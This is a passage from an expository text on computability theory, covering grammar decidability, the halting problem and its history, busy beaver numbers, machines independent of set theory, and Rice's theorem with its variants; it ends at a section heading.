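For example, the doubling grammar does not generate *aaa*. If a program searches for *aaa*, the rule L → LD keeps producing new strings, so the program never halts. The language is still decidable, because another program can count the *a*'s and check whether their number is a power of two. The search shows only that every Type 0 language is semi-decidable.

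Lecture notes from Georgia Tech point out that, by the Church–Turing thesis, no other kind of grammar can generate more languages than Type 0 grammars do. This assumes that a person could apply the other grammar's rules mechanically. A Turing machine could then search through its derivations, and the first construction would turn that machine into a Type 0 grammar.

### When the search can stop

The rules of a Type 1 grammar never shorten a string, so the program can discard every string longer than the target. It can also discard every string it has already found, since the search already covers whatever follows from that string. With these changes, the search always ends. If a row contains no new strings, the program halts and answers no.

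Suppose that a grammar has five symbols, counting terminals and variables together, and that the target has length 10. The number of strings of length 1 to 10 is

5 + 5² + 5³ + … + 5¹⁰ = 12,207,030.

Each row before the last must add at least one new string, so the search ends after at most 12,207,030 rows, whatever the rules are. For a target of length 20, the same calculation gives about 119 trillion strings. Membership is still decidable, but this method quickly becomes impractical.

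In a Type 0 grammar, strings may grow and then shrink, so a search that discards long strings can miss every derivation of the target. In the doubling grammar, every derivation of *aa* passes through longer strings, such as LD*a*R. A length limit slightly above the target's length would be enough here. But in a grammar that simulates a Turing machine, the limit must allow for all the tape the machine uses, which may be far longer than its input.

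For each string that a grammar generates, some limit is high enough. We can take any derivation of the string and use the length of the longest string in it. The difficulty lies in computing a limit before we know whether a derivation exists. *A program can do this for a given grammar exactly when the grammar's language is decidable.*

Suppose first that a program computes a high enough limit for every string in the language, and some number for every other string. Only finitely many strings are within the limit, so we can search them all, as we did for Type 1, and answer no if we don't find the target. The language is then decidable.

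Now suppose the language is decidable. Given a string, we decide whether it belongs to the language. If it does, we run the breadth-first search until it finds a derivation, which it must, and report the length of the longest string in that derivation. If it does not, we can report any number.

Some Type 0 grammars therefore have no computable limit. One is the grammar for machines that halt on a blank tape, because its language is undecidable, as the next section proves. Other Type 0 grammars, including the doubling grammar, generate decidable languages. *Feynman Meets Turing* (2026) notes that the hierarchy has no separate type for decidable languages.

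### A program's text and a program's behavior

People sometimes say that a programming language such as Python is context-free, and also that it is Turing-complete, meaning that its programs can do anything a Turing machine can. The two statements concern different sets of strings, so they do not assign the same set to both Type 2 and Type 0.

The texts of all well-formed Python programs form a single formal language. Text with an unclosed bracket, for example, does not belong to it. Context-free rules cover most, but not all, of what a compiler or interpreter checks to decide whether a program is well-formed. Many programming languages require programmers to declare each variable before using it, and a context-free grammar cannot enforce this when names can be of any length. A compiler enforces it by keeping a list of the declared names, so the check is still decidable. In C++, checking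 whether a program is well-formed is undecidable, because programs can carry out arbitrary computations during compilation. C++ compilers stop these computations at a preset depth.

Each program that reads a string and may output "yes" has a language, which is the set of inputs for which it outputs "yes". One program's language might be the even numbers, and another's might be the polynomial equations that have integer solutions. The languages of all possible Python programs are exactly the Type 0 languages.

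The program for polynomial equations takes only a few lines of code, and a computer can check its syntax in a fraction of a second. But no procedure can determine, for every equation, whether the program will ever produce an answer. Python's grammar describes how programmers may write loops and conditions, but it doesn't limit how long a loop may run.

The study of program texts as formal languages began with ALGOL 60. It was the first language described in Backus–Naur form, a notation for context-free rules, according to HOPL's *ALGOL 60*, an entry in an online history of programming languages. The designers did not take this notation from linguistics. In *Context-Free Grammars and Pushdown Storage*, Chomsky (1962) credited Seymour Ginsburg and H. Gordon Rice with pointing out that ALGOL has a context-free grammar, citing their memorandum of January 1961. Their full paper was *Two families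 of languages related to ALGOL* (1962). In *Translation*, a history of early ALGOL compilers, de Beer (2006) writes that formal languages became an intrinsic part of compiler writing from then on.

The same Rice had proved Rice's theorem about a decade earlier. That theorem concerns the languages that programs recognize, and it holds regardless of the syntax used to write the programs.

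## Why can no program decide whether every program halts?

Rice's theorem builds on an earlier result about halting. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. It is semi-decidable because we can run the program and answer yes if it stops. A decision procedure would also have to answer no, after finitely many steps, whenever the program runs forever.

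### The proof

Suppose that someone has written a program `halts(p, x)` that decides the halting problem. It takes the text of any program p and any input x, and it always stops. It returns true if p halts on x and false if p runs forever on x. We can then write another program, q, whose input is the text of a program:

```
1  q(p):
2      if halts(p, p):
3          loop forever
4      else:
5          stop
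```

Line 2 determines whether p would halt when given its own text as input. This input is allowed because a program's text is a string like any other. If p would halt, q loops forever on line 3; otherwise, q halts on line 5. So when q is given p, it always does the opposite of what p would do with the same input.

We run q on its own text, so line 2 calls `halts(q, q)`. If the call returns true, q loops forever, and if it returns false, q stops. Either answer is wrong, which contradicts our assumption that `halts` is always right. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) note in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that the argument works for essentially any definition of computation.

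The contradiction shows that one of our assumptions is false. We can certainly give q its own text, and if `halts` is a program, then q is too, since it adds only a condition and a loop. The false assumption must therefore be that someone could write `halts`. This holds whether `halts` simulates p, analyzes p's text or uses a method nobody has thought of yet, because the proof assumes only that `halts` is a program that always returns the correct answer.

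We used the same diagonal argument earlier to find a decidable language that no Type 1 grammar generates, since the reversed diagonal described a language outside the list. Here the list contains every program, so no program can behave like the reversed diagonal, yet `halts` would let us write one.

By Post's theorem about complements, no program halts exactly on the pairs (p, x) for which p runs forever on x. We can still recognize some of these pairs. If a Turing machine returns to an earlier configuration, with the same tape, head position and state, it will repeat the same steps forever. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the difficulty therefore lies entirely with programs that run forever without repeating a configuration, such as a fruitless search through larger and larger numbers.

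### Blank tapes and grammars

The halting problem remains undecidable for machines that start on a blank tape. Given a machine M and an input *w*, we can build a machine that writes *w* on its blank tape, returns to the first square and then runs M. The new machine halts exactly when M halts on *w*, so a decider for blank tapes would decide the original problem. We have already seen a Type 0 grammar that generates the codes of all machines that halt on a blank tape. Its language is therefore undecidable.

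The same applies to the question of whether a given Type 0 grammar generates a given string. Take any M and *w*, alter M so that it answers yes whenever it halts, and translate it into a grammar as in the last section. The grammar generates *w* exactly when M halts on *w*. *A program that decided membership for every Type 0 grammar would therefore decide the halting problem.*

### Who proved it?

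Turing's 1936 paper does not mention halting, although textbooks often credit it with the theorem. Turing intended his machines to print the digits of a number forever. He called a machine circle-free if it prints infinitely many 0s and 1s, and circular otherwise. A circular machine need not be stuck in a loop. For example, Hamkins and Nenu describe a program that prints a digit whenever it finds another pair of primes that differ by two. If there are only finitely many such pairs, the program is circular, even though it keeps testing new numbers forever.

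Turing first proved that no machine can decide which programs are circle-free. If a machine could, we could list all the circle-free programs p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. We could then compute a sequence whose *n*th digit is the opposite of the *n*th digit that pₙ prints. The program that computes this sequence is circle-free, so it should be on the list, but its output differs from the output of every program on it.

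Turing then considered the printing problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever prints a 0. Suppose some method solves it. For any program p, let pₖ be a copy of p that prints a different symbol in place of its first *k* 0s, so that pₖ prints a 0 exactly when p prints more than *k* of them. Let r be a program that applies the method to p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, and prints a 0 if it finds a copy that never prints one. Then r prints a 0 exactly when p prints only finitely many 0s, so we can learn whether p prints infinitely many 0s by applying the method to r. The same procedure works for 1s, so we could decide whether p is circle-free, which Turing had just proved impossible.

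The printing problem is closely related to the halting problem. We can alter any program so that it prints a special symbol just before it halts and at no other time. A method that determined whether the altered program prints this symbol would determine whether the original halts.

Stephen Kleene stated the halting version in his 1952 book *Introduction to Metamathematics* and gave a self-referential proof. Martin Davis called it the "halting problem" in *Computability and Unsolvability* (1958). In *The origins of the halting problem*, Lucas (2021) searched the literature from 1936 to 1958 for earlier uses of the name and found only one, in a 1957 book by Hartley Rogers, who had seen Davis's manuscript and credited Turing. Davis thought he had probably first used the term in lectures in 1952.

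In 1965 the computer scientist Christopher Strachey published a version of the proof for programmers in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. He had never seen a proof in print, and he had forgotten the details of one that Turing explained to him in a railway carriage in 1953. Strachey supposed that there was a function T, where T[R] is true if the routine R terminates and false if it does not. He then defined a routine P that loops forever if T[P] is true and returns if T[P] is false. Since T[P] is wrong either way, he concluded that T cannot exist.

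H. G. ApSimon objected that T does exist. Every routine either terminates or does not, so T has a definite value for each one, even if nobody knows what it is. ApSimon argued that the contradiction shows that P is not a program, because a computer cannot carry out the instruction to evaluate T[P]. egdaylight, who writes about the history of computing, agrees and says in modern terms that T is a function, but not a computable one. The objection corrects Strachey's wording but does not affect the letter's main claim that nobody can write a program that computes T.

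Lucas argues that it is incorrect to credit Turing with the halting theorem, because Turing was not interested in machines that halt and because printing and halting are different properties. For example, we can take a program whose halting behavior is hard to determine and add an instruction at the start that prints a 0. The new program obviously prints a 0, but it is no easier to tell whether it halts.

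Hamkins and Nenu quote eleven writers, including Hamkins himself, who credit Turing with the theorem. They agree that it is not in his 1936 paper, but think it is fair to say that he "essentially proved" it. Mathematicians often credit people with results that follow directly from their work, and getting from the printing problem to the halting problem requires no new idea. Lucas does not dispute the mathematics, and proves that the two problems are equally hard. The disagreement is over whether Turing should get credit for a theorem one easy step beyond what he wrote down.

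### Patching the checker

For any single program and input, there is a correct answer to whether the program halts, as ApSimon insisted. There is also a program that prints that answer, as there is for any single question. The theorem rules out a single program that gives the right answer for every program and input.

We can work out the answer for the program in the proof. Let c be a checker that never gives a wrong answer but sometimes runs forever without giving one. We build q as before, with c in place of `halts`. Any answer c returned about q running on its own text would be wrong, so c returns none, and q never gets past line 2. This proves that q runs forever on its own text, although c never returns that answer.

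Adding this answer to the checker doesn't make it work for every program. We can write a new checker, c₁, that answers "runs forever" for this one case and otherwise does the same as c. Its answer is correct, because q still calls the old checker. But we can also build a program q₁ that calls c₁, and c₁ fails on q₁ in the same way. Another patch gives c₂, which fails on q₂. A program that generated all these patches automatically and used them together would still be one program, so we could build a new q from it.

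It also doesn't help to make a checker recognize the q that calls it. If the checker returns "halts", this q loops, and if it returns "runs forever", this q stops. Only a different checker can give the right answer. Each patch does make a checker slightly better, so *every checker that makes no mistakes can be improved, and none is the best.*

### The busy beaver function

The program q is a hard case that contains a whole halting checker. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced a way to study how small hard cases can be. Some Turing machines with *n* states, not counting the halting state, and two symbols, 1 and blank, halt when started on a blank tape. S(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any of these halting machines takes, and Σ(*n*) is the largest number of 1s that any of them leaves on its tape. People call both functions the busy beaver function.

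A one-state machine starts on a blank square. It either halts on its first step or moves to another blank square and repeats the same rule forever, so S(1) = 1. Of the two-state machines that halt, the following one runs the longest.

| State | Scanned symbol | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | blank | 1 | right | B |
| A | 1 | 1 | left | B |
| B | blank | 1 | left | A |
| B | 1 | 1 | right | halt |

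If we write H for the halting state and □ for a blank, its run is

A□ ⇒ 1B□ ⇒ A11 ⇒ B□11 ⇒ A□111 ⇒ 1B111 ⇒ 11H11.

This takes six steps, and S(2) = 6.

S(*n*) is a definite number for every *n*, because there are only finitely many *n*-state machines. But no program can compute it for every *n*. If one could, we could decide whether any *n*-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for S(*n*) steps, since a machine that has not halted by then never will. The restriction to two symbols makes no difference, because a machine can represent other symbols as groups of 1s and blanks.

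S also grows faster than any function that a program can compute. *For every computable function f, S(n) is greater than f(n) for all large enough n.* To prove this, we can assume that *f* never decreases, since we could otherwise replace *f*(*n*) with the largest of *f*(1), …, *f*(*n*). For each *m*, we build a machine that works in two stages:

1. It writes *m* 1s on the blank tape. This takes *m* states, each of which writes a 1, moves right and passes to the next state.
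2. It reads off *m*, computes *f*(2*m* + 1), and counts down from that number to zero before halting. This takes some fixed number of states, *c*, which is the same for every *m*.

The machine has *m* + *c* states and halts after more than *f*(2*m* + 1) steps. If *m* is at least *c*, then *m* + *c* is at most 2*m*. Like *f*, S never decreases, so S(2*m*) is at least S(*m* + *c*), which is greater than *f*(2*m* + 1). It follows that S(2*m*) is greater than *f*(2*m*) and S(2*m* + 1) is greater than *f*(2*m* + 1). Therefore S(*n*) is greater than *f*(*n*) for every *n* from 2*c* upward.

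### The known values

| States | S(*n*) | Settled by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Radó |
| 2 | 6 | Radó |
| 3 | 21 | Shen Lin and Radó |
| 4 | 107 | Allen Brady, 1983 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | bbchallenge collaboration, 2024 |
| 6 | unknown | |

In 1963 Radó described the four-state case as "entirely hopeless at present". In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and the next year Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that this was the longest run. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof that it is. A group of mostly amateur researchers developed the proof online, and Coq, a proof checker like Lean, has verified it.

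A five-state machine has ten rules, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each rule either halts the machine or specifies one of two symbols, two directions and five next states, which gives 21 options per rule and 21¹⁰ = 16,679,880,978,201 machines. After leaving out machines that duplicate the behavior of others, the collaboration still had 181,385,789 to settle. Halting machines were easy, since a computer can quickly simulate 47 million steps, but proving that the others never halt was hard.

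Since no decider works for all machines, the collaboration wrote many, each for a particular family. Most search for a set of configurations that the machine can never leave and that includes the starting configuration but no halting ones. If such a set exists, the machine runs forever. In a simple case, the machine's rule for state A on a blank is to move right and stay in A, and the set consists of all configurations in which the machine is in state A with only blanks ahead.

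All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, and the Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. The full proof does not conflict with the halting theorem, because it covers a finite set of machines.

For six states, the search has reached unsolved mathematical problems. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, 608 machines were still undecided on October 30, 2026, counting equivalent machines once. One of them, Antihydra, runs a process similar to the Collatz process. It starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts if, at any point, it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Odd and even numbers seem to appear about equally often, so Antihydra almost certainly runs forever, but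 nobody has proved it.

The longest known halting run of a six-state machine, which a contributor called mxdys found in June 2025, takes more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. Here 10↑↑*k* stands for a tower of *k* tens, each the exponent of the one below, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. The full expression is evaluated from right to left. No computer could simulate this run step by step, so mathematicians have to prove that such a machine halts by finding patterns in what it does.

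Slightly larger machines can test famous conjectures. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that checks one even number after another and halts if it finds an exception. Determining S(25) would therefore settle the conjecture, at least in principle. Another machine, with 744 states, halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false.

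### Machines that set theory cannot settle

Proofs like these start from axioms, and any fixed set of axioms leaves some machines unsettled. Suppose a computer can check proofs from the axioms, and the axioms never imply that a halting machine runs forever. If they implied that every machine that runs forever does so, we could decide halting. We would alternate between running the machine and searching for a proof that it never halts, until the machine halted or we found a proof. Since no program can decide halting, some machine runs forever but can't be proved to do so from those axioms.

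Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a standard set of axioms from which mathematicians can derive almost all of mathematics. We can build a machine for which ZF cannot settle whether it halts. The machine goes through all proofs in ZF and halts if it finds one that derives a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever. But Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so no proof in ZF shows that the machine runs forever.

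Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, constructed the first explicit example, with 7,910 states. It relied on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the smaller machines that followed. Andrew Wade had reached 432 states by August 2025. Between October 11 and 21, 2026, four more records brought the count down to 215. The discoverers of two of these machines used ChatGPT, and the last three have computer-checked proofs written with Claude's help.

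If ZF cannot settle whether an *n*-state machine halts, it cannot determine S(*n*), because knowing S(*n*) would tell us how long to run the machine before concluding that it never halts. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson infers that any fixed axioms can establish only finitely many values of the function. The smallest *n* for which ZF cannot determine S(*n*) is between 6 and 215. It is at least 6 because the methods used for five states all work within ZF. Aaronson had conjectured that it is at most 20, but after the six-state record of June 2025, he wrote in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should lower his estimate.

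Stronger axioms can settle whether the 215-state machine halts. For example, adding the axiom of choice and an axiom about very large infinite sets called subtle cardinals lets us prove that ZF is consistent, and hence that the machine never halts. But there are other machines that this stronger theory can't prove either halt or run forever, and BusyBeaverWiki lists one with 493 states.

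## What does Rice's theorem rule out, and what does it leave open?

Halting is one property of a program's behavior. Rice's theorem extends the same limit to nearly all of them: *every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable.*

A property is semantic if it depends only on a program's input-output behavior, meaning which inputs the program halts on and what it outputs for them. Two programs that behave identically therefore have the same semantic properties, even if their code differs. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one does not.

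"Sorts every list correctly" meets both conditions, because it depends only on a program's outputs and some programs sort correctly while others don't. By Rice's theorem, it is therefore undecidable, as are "halts on every input", "outputs 0 for some input" and "computes the same function as this other program". Any specification that concerns only a program's outputs defines a semantic property, so general verification is impossible if some programs meet the specification and others don't.

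### The proof

The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Suppose that someone has written a program `sorts(p)` that decides whether p sorts every list correctly. To find out whether a machine M halts on an input x, we write the following program, with the code of M and x copied into its text:

```
1  t(list):
2      run M on x and ignore its output
3      return merge_sort(list)
```

Merge sort is a standard sorting method. If M halts on x, then t reaches line 3 and sorts every list correctly. If M runs forever on x, then t never gets past line 2 and sorts nothing. So t sorts every list exactly when M halts on x, and `sorts(t)` decides whether M halts on x. This test always finishes, because we never run t and only pass its text to `sorts`, which always stops. Since no program decides the halting problem, nobody can write `sorts`.

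For the general theorem, take any non-trivial semantic property, and let `loop` be a program that runs forever on every input. Suppose first that `loop` lacks the property. Some program g has it, because the property is non-trivial. We write a program t that runs M on x and then runs g on t's own input. If M halts on x, t behaves exactly like g and has the property, but if M runs forever, t behaves exactly like `loop` and lacks it. Applying a decider for the property to t would therefore decide whether M halts on x.

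Now suppose that `loop` has the property. For example, `loop` satisfies "never outputs a wrongly sorted list", which is partial correctness for sorting, because it never outputs anything. We choose a program g that lacks the property, such as one that returns every list unchanged, and build t as before. If M halts on x, t behaves like g and lacks the property. If M runs forever, t behaves like `loop` and has it. We could therefore determine whether M halts on x by reversing the answer of a decider for the property.

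The proof uses both conditions of the theorem. Without non-triviality, there might be no suitable g. The property must also depend only on behavior, because t behaves like g or `loop` but never has the same text as either.

### A proof without the two cases

The case distinction about `loop` relies on the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. Constructive logic does not include this principle, and asserting "A or B" in it requires a way of finding out which of the two holds. Brossard (2026), in *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem*, avoids the case distinction by using two test programs instead of one. Rocq, the proof checker formerly named Coq, has verified the proof.

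Brossard starts from polynomial equations instead of the halting problem. Let e₀ be a program that lacks the property and e₁ one that has it. For any polynomial equation, we write two programs, S₀ and S₁, which both begin by searching for a solution in non-negative integers. If the search succeeds, S₀ goes on to behave like e₀, and S₁ like e₁. For the equation *x*² − *y*² − *z*² − 1 = 0, both programs find the solution (1, 0, 0), so S₁ has the property and S₀ lacks it. For *x*² + 1 = 0, both search forever and so behave identically, which means a decider for the property must give the same answer for both, whichever it is. We could therefore tell whether any given equation has a solution by checking whether the decider's two answers differ. No algorithm can do this for every equation, by Matiyasevich's theorem, so the decider cannot exist.

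The undecidability of the halting problem then follows as a special case of Rice's theorem, which reverses the usual order. The new proof contains no self-reference of its own, but it takes the undecidability of polynomial equations from an existing Rocq library, which proves it by reduction from the halting problem. The full argument therefore still starts from the halting problem. The formal version represents a program as a function of an input and a step limit, and Brossard argues outside Rocq that the result carries over to Turing machines.

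Brossard presents earlier proofs of Rice's theorem, including one in Coq, as dependent on excluded middle. However, Forster and Smolka (2018), in *Call-by-Value Lambda Calculus as a Model of Computation in Coq*, had already verified the theorem constructively for programs in a small functional language. Forster (2021), in *Parametric Church's Thesis*, added two more proofs that do without excluded middle, one by reduction from an undecidable problem and the other using a theorem about self-reference. The usual case distinction, on whether `loop` has the property, is also valid in constructive logic, because the proof assumes a decider for the property and we can run it on `loop`. The new part of Brossard's proof is its use of polynomial equations.

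### Testing the conditions

The table shows what happens when a property fails one of the theorem's conditions. A program's language is the set of inputs for which it outputs "yes".

| Property of a program | Semantic? | Non-trivial? | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts every list correctly | yes | yes | no |
| Accepts a Type 3 language | yes | yes | no |
| Accepts a Type 0 language | yes | no | yes |
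| Has fewer than 100 lines | no | yes | yes |
| Halts on x within 1,000 steps | no | yes | yes |
| Halts when given its own text | no | yes | no |
| Runs in polynomial time | no | yes | no |

Every program accepts a Type 0 language, so a procedure that always answers yes correctly decides whether a program's language is Type 0. Only some programs accept a Type 3 language, so by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide, for every program, whether some finite automaton accepts the same language.

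We can decide whether a program halts on x within 1,000 steps by running it for 1,000 steps. This property is not semantic, because making a program count to 1,000 before it starts work can change whether it halts in time without changing its outputs. We can even decide whether a Turing machine halts within 1,000 steps on *every* input. The machine moves at most one square per step, so it cannot read past the first 1,000 symbols in that time, and it is enough to test all inputs of up to 1,000 symbols. There are finitely many of these, though far too many to test in practice.

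A property outside the scope of Rice's theorem can still be undecidable. One example is whether a program halts when given its own text as input. The proof of the halting theorem in the last section used the supposed checker only for this question, so it shows that the question is undecidable. The property is not semantic, because two programs with the same behavior can have different texts and so receive different inputs, and one may halt while the other does not.

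Running in polynomial time means that the number of steps never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the length of the input, such as 5*n*³. This is not a semantic property either, since a fast program and a slow one can have the same outputs. We can prove that it is undecidable by a separate reduction. Given M and x, we write a program that does the following on an input of length *n*:

1. It runs M on x for *n* steps.
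2. If M has halted by then, it counts to 2ⁿ.
3. It outputs 0 and stops.

If M runs forever on x, the program never reaches the count in step 2 and runs in polynomial time. If M halts after *k* steps, the program counts to 2ⁿ on every input of length *k* or more, which takes more than polynomial time. A decider for polynomial running time would therefore decide halting. All the programs in this reduction halt on every input and output 0, so the property is undecidable even when we know which function a program computes.

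Whether a property counts as semantic also depends on what we mean by behavior. Some versions of Rice's theorem consider only a program's language, so outputting "no" on an input and running forever on it count as the same behavior. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* points out that these versions do not directly cover whether a program runs forever on some input, although this is undecidable. The version we proved above does cover it, because it treats halting as part of behavior. Neither kind covers whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776, which is decidable.

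### Properties that involve running time

Programmers often care about how fast a program runs as well as what it outputs. Researchers have extended Rice's theorem to many properties that combine the two.

*Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations* (Moyen and Simonsen, 2017) restates Rice's theorem in a way that clarifies the idea behind these extensions. Two programs belong to the same group if they compute the same function. A semantic property holds for either every program in a group or none of them, so the programs that have it form a collection of whole groups. By Rice's theorem, the only decidable collections of whole groups are the empty one and the one that contains every program. We can then form smaller groups by also requiring programs to have the same running time, and ask whether the same result holds.

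Andrea Asperti proved in 2008 that Rice's theorem still holds when programs are grouped by running time as well as by the function they compute, under some assumptions about how running times add up when one program passes its output to another. Two programs belong to the same group if they compute the same function and their running times grow at the same rate, even if one always takes twice as long as the other. *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2021) generalizes this work and illustrates it with sorting. Merge sort takes time proportional to *n* log *n* to sort *n* items, while insertion sort, a simpler method, can take time proportional to *n*². No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it sorts correctly in time proportional to *n* log *n*.

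We can prove this with a program that examines its own text. Such programs exist in every general-purpose programming language. A program can store a copy of its instructions as data and rebuild its whole text by writing out this copy twice, once as instructions and once as data. Suppose that `fast_sort(p)` decides whether p sorts correctly in time proportional to *n* log *n*, and consider this program:

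```
1  s(list):
2      if fast_sort(text of s):
3          return insertion_sort(list)
4      else:
5          return merge_sort(list)
```

Line 2 takes the same amount of time for every list, so it does not affect how fast the running time grows. If `fast_sort` returns yes, s uses insertion sort and is too slow. If it returns no, s uses merge sort and is fast enough. Either answer is wrong, so `fast_sort` cannot exist.

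This proof uses only the fact that every program that behaves like merge sort has the property and no program that behaves like insertion sort does, so the property need not consist of whole groups. Baldan and colleagues credit this weaker condition to work Moyen and Simonsen published in 2019. For ordinary input-output behavior, a property is undecidable if all programs for one function have it and all programs for another function lack it, even if other functions have some programs with the property and some without. "Halts when given its own text" is such a property, because every program that halts on all inputs has it and every program that halts on none lacks it.

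The same argument limits verifiers that allow one kind of error in order to avoid another. Suppose that a verifier v always answers "approve" or "reject" and never approves a program that sorts incorrectly. We write a program that gives its own text to v, returns its input list unchanged if v approves, and uses merge sort if v rejects. If v approved this program, the program would leave lists unsorted, and v would have approved an incorrect program. So v must reject the program, even though it then sorts correctly.

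The same argument works if we replace merge sort with a program for any other function. Baldan and colleagues conclude that, *for every computable function, a sound verifier that always answers must reject some program that computes it.* A rejection alone therefore does not tell us which function the program computes, and we may still be able to verify the program in another way. We have just proved, for example, that the program above sorts correctly, given that v never approves an incorrect program.

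Baldan and colleagues' results also cover the values of variables while a program is running. They prove that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether a relation such as 2*x* − 3*y* = 1 always holds when the program reaches a certain line. This remains undecidable for programs that can only set a variable to 0, copy one variable to another, add 1 while copying, choose arbitrarily between branches, and check whether two values are equal, because such programs can still simulate any computation.

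A similar limit applies to tools that rewrite programs to make them faster. On single-tape Turing machines, every such tool leaves at least one program whose running time grows at the same rate as before. This holds even if the tool can change what programs compute.

### Rice's 1953 paper

In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) studied semi-decidable sets of non-negative integers, each specified by a function that lists its members. Rice proved that no procedure can always tell from such a function whether the set it lists belongs to a given class, such as the class of all finite sets, unless the class contains every semi-decidable set or none.

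This result appears in the paper as a corollary. The main argument concerns classes that are only semi-decidable, meaning that some procedure halts exactly on the functions whose sets belong to the class. Rice proved two facts about any such class, provided it is not empty:

- It contains at least one finite set.
- If it contains a finite set, it also contains every larger semi-decidable set that includes this finite set.

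The set of all non-negative integers includes every finite set, so it belongs to every non-empty semi-decidable class. Suppose a decidable class contains some semi-decidable sets but not others. Then the class and its complement are both semi-decidable and non-empty, so both contain the set of all non-negative integers, which is impossible.

Rice also explained the corollary informally. Any information about a set amounts to a property that some sets have and others lack, so no general method can extract any information about a set from a function that lists it. Rice added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." At the end of the paper, Rice proved that there is still no general method even if the functions are restricted to those that always give an output.

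Rice's theorem permits special methods that identify some correct sorting programs, and these are easy to find. People have proved that merge sort is correct, so a procedure can compare any program's text with a standard version of merge sort, answer "yes" if they match, and answer "unknown" otherwise. We can improve the procedure by adding more programs that have been proved correct, or by making it recognize small changes that don't affect the outputs.

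### Properties that finite evidence can confirm

Some semantic properties are undecidable but semi-decidable. To confirm that a program outputs 7 for the input 3, we can run it on 3 and halt if it outputs 7. To confirm that it halts on at least ten inputs, we can alternate between runs on all inputs, as in listing a language's members, and halt once ten runs have finished. In both examples, finitely many input-output pairs confirm the property, whatever the program does on other inputs.

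Rice described a general way to construct semi-decidable classes of sets. A program lists finite sets, which Rice called key sets, and the class consists of every semi-decidable set that includes at least one of them. To test a function, we watch the values it produces and halt as soon as they include all the members of some key set. Rice conjectured that every semi-decidable class arises in this way. The conjecture is correct, and logicians call the result the Rice–Shapiro theorem, after Rice and Norman Shapiro.

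In terms of programs, a finite part of a program's behavior is a finite table of its input-output pairs. We can treat the table as a program in its own right, which gives the listed outputs and runs forever on all other inputs. The theorem then states that *if a semantic property is semi-decidable, a program has it exactly when some finite part of the program's behavior has it.*

The proof relies on the fact that no procedure halts on exactly the pairs (M, x) for which M runs forever on x, a consequence of the halting theorem. A semi-decidable property could violate the theorem being proved in two ways, and either would give us such a procedure.

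Suppose first that a program *g* has the property but no finite part of its behavior does. Given *M* and *x*, we write a new program that, on input *y*, runs *M* on *x* for as many steps as *y* has symbols. If *M* halts within this limit, the new program loops forever, and otherwise it behaves like *g* on *y*. If *M* runs forever on *x*, the new program always behaves like *g*, so it has the property. If *M* halts after *k* steps, the new program can give outputs only for inputs with fewer than *k* symbols. There are finitely many such inputs, so its behavior is a finite part of *g*'s, and it lacks the property. A procedure that semi-decides the property would therefore halt on the new program exactly when *M* runs forever on *x*.

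Suppose instead that some finite part of g's behavior has the property but g does not. We write a program that first looks up its input in a table of that finite part and gives the listed output if there is one. Otherwise, it runs M on x and, if M halts, behaves like g. If M runs forever, the program's behavior is just the finite table, so it has the property. If M halts, the program behaves like g on every input, so it lacks the property. If we could semi-decide the property, we could again detect when M runs forever.

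The theorem implies that the property "sorts every list correctly" is not semi-decidable. A program that sorts only finitely many lists and runs forever on all others lacks this property, so no finite part of a correct sorting program's behavior has it. Therefore, even a verifier that may run forever on incorrect programs cannot approve every correct sorting program without also approving an incorrect one.

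"Never outputs a wrongly sorted list" is not semi-decidable either, for a different reason. The empty table has this property and is a finite part of every program's behavior. If the property were semi-decidable, every program would have it, including programs that sort wrongly.

These results match common experience that tests can reveal errors but cannot show that there are none. A program that has sorted a million lists correctly may still fail on the next one. For a particular program, however, we can learn more from its text than from any number of tests. For example, a proof that merge sort is correct covers every possible list.

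## How far from decidable is program correctness?

A program is correct or incorrect only relative to a specification. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) reproduces a short program that Tony Hoare used as an example in 1969. The program uses repeated subtraction to divide x by y, and all its variables hold non-negative integers.

```
1  r := x
2  q := 0
3  while y <= r:
4      r := r - y
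5      q := q + 1
```

For x = 17 and y = 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2, and q ends at 3. The specification is that the final values satisfy x = r + y·q and r < y, which makes q the quotient and r the remainder. These values satisfy both conditions, since 17 = 2 + 5·3 and 2 < 5.

If y = 0, line 4 leaves r unchanged and the loop runs forever, so the program gives no output. It is still partially correct, meaning that whenever it halts on a permitted input, its output meets the specification. Total correctness also requires the program to halt on every permitted input. Our program is totally correct if the specification permits only positive values of y, but not if it permits y = 0. A program that runs forever on every input is partially correct for every specification.

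### Counting quantifiers

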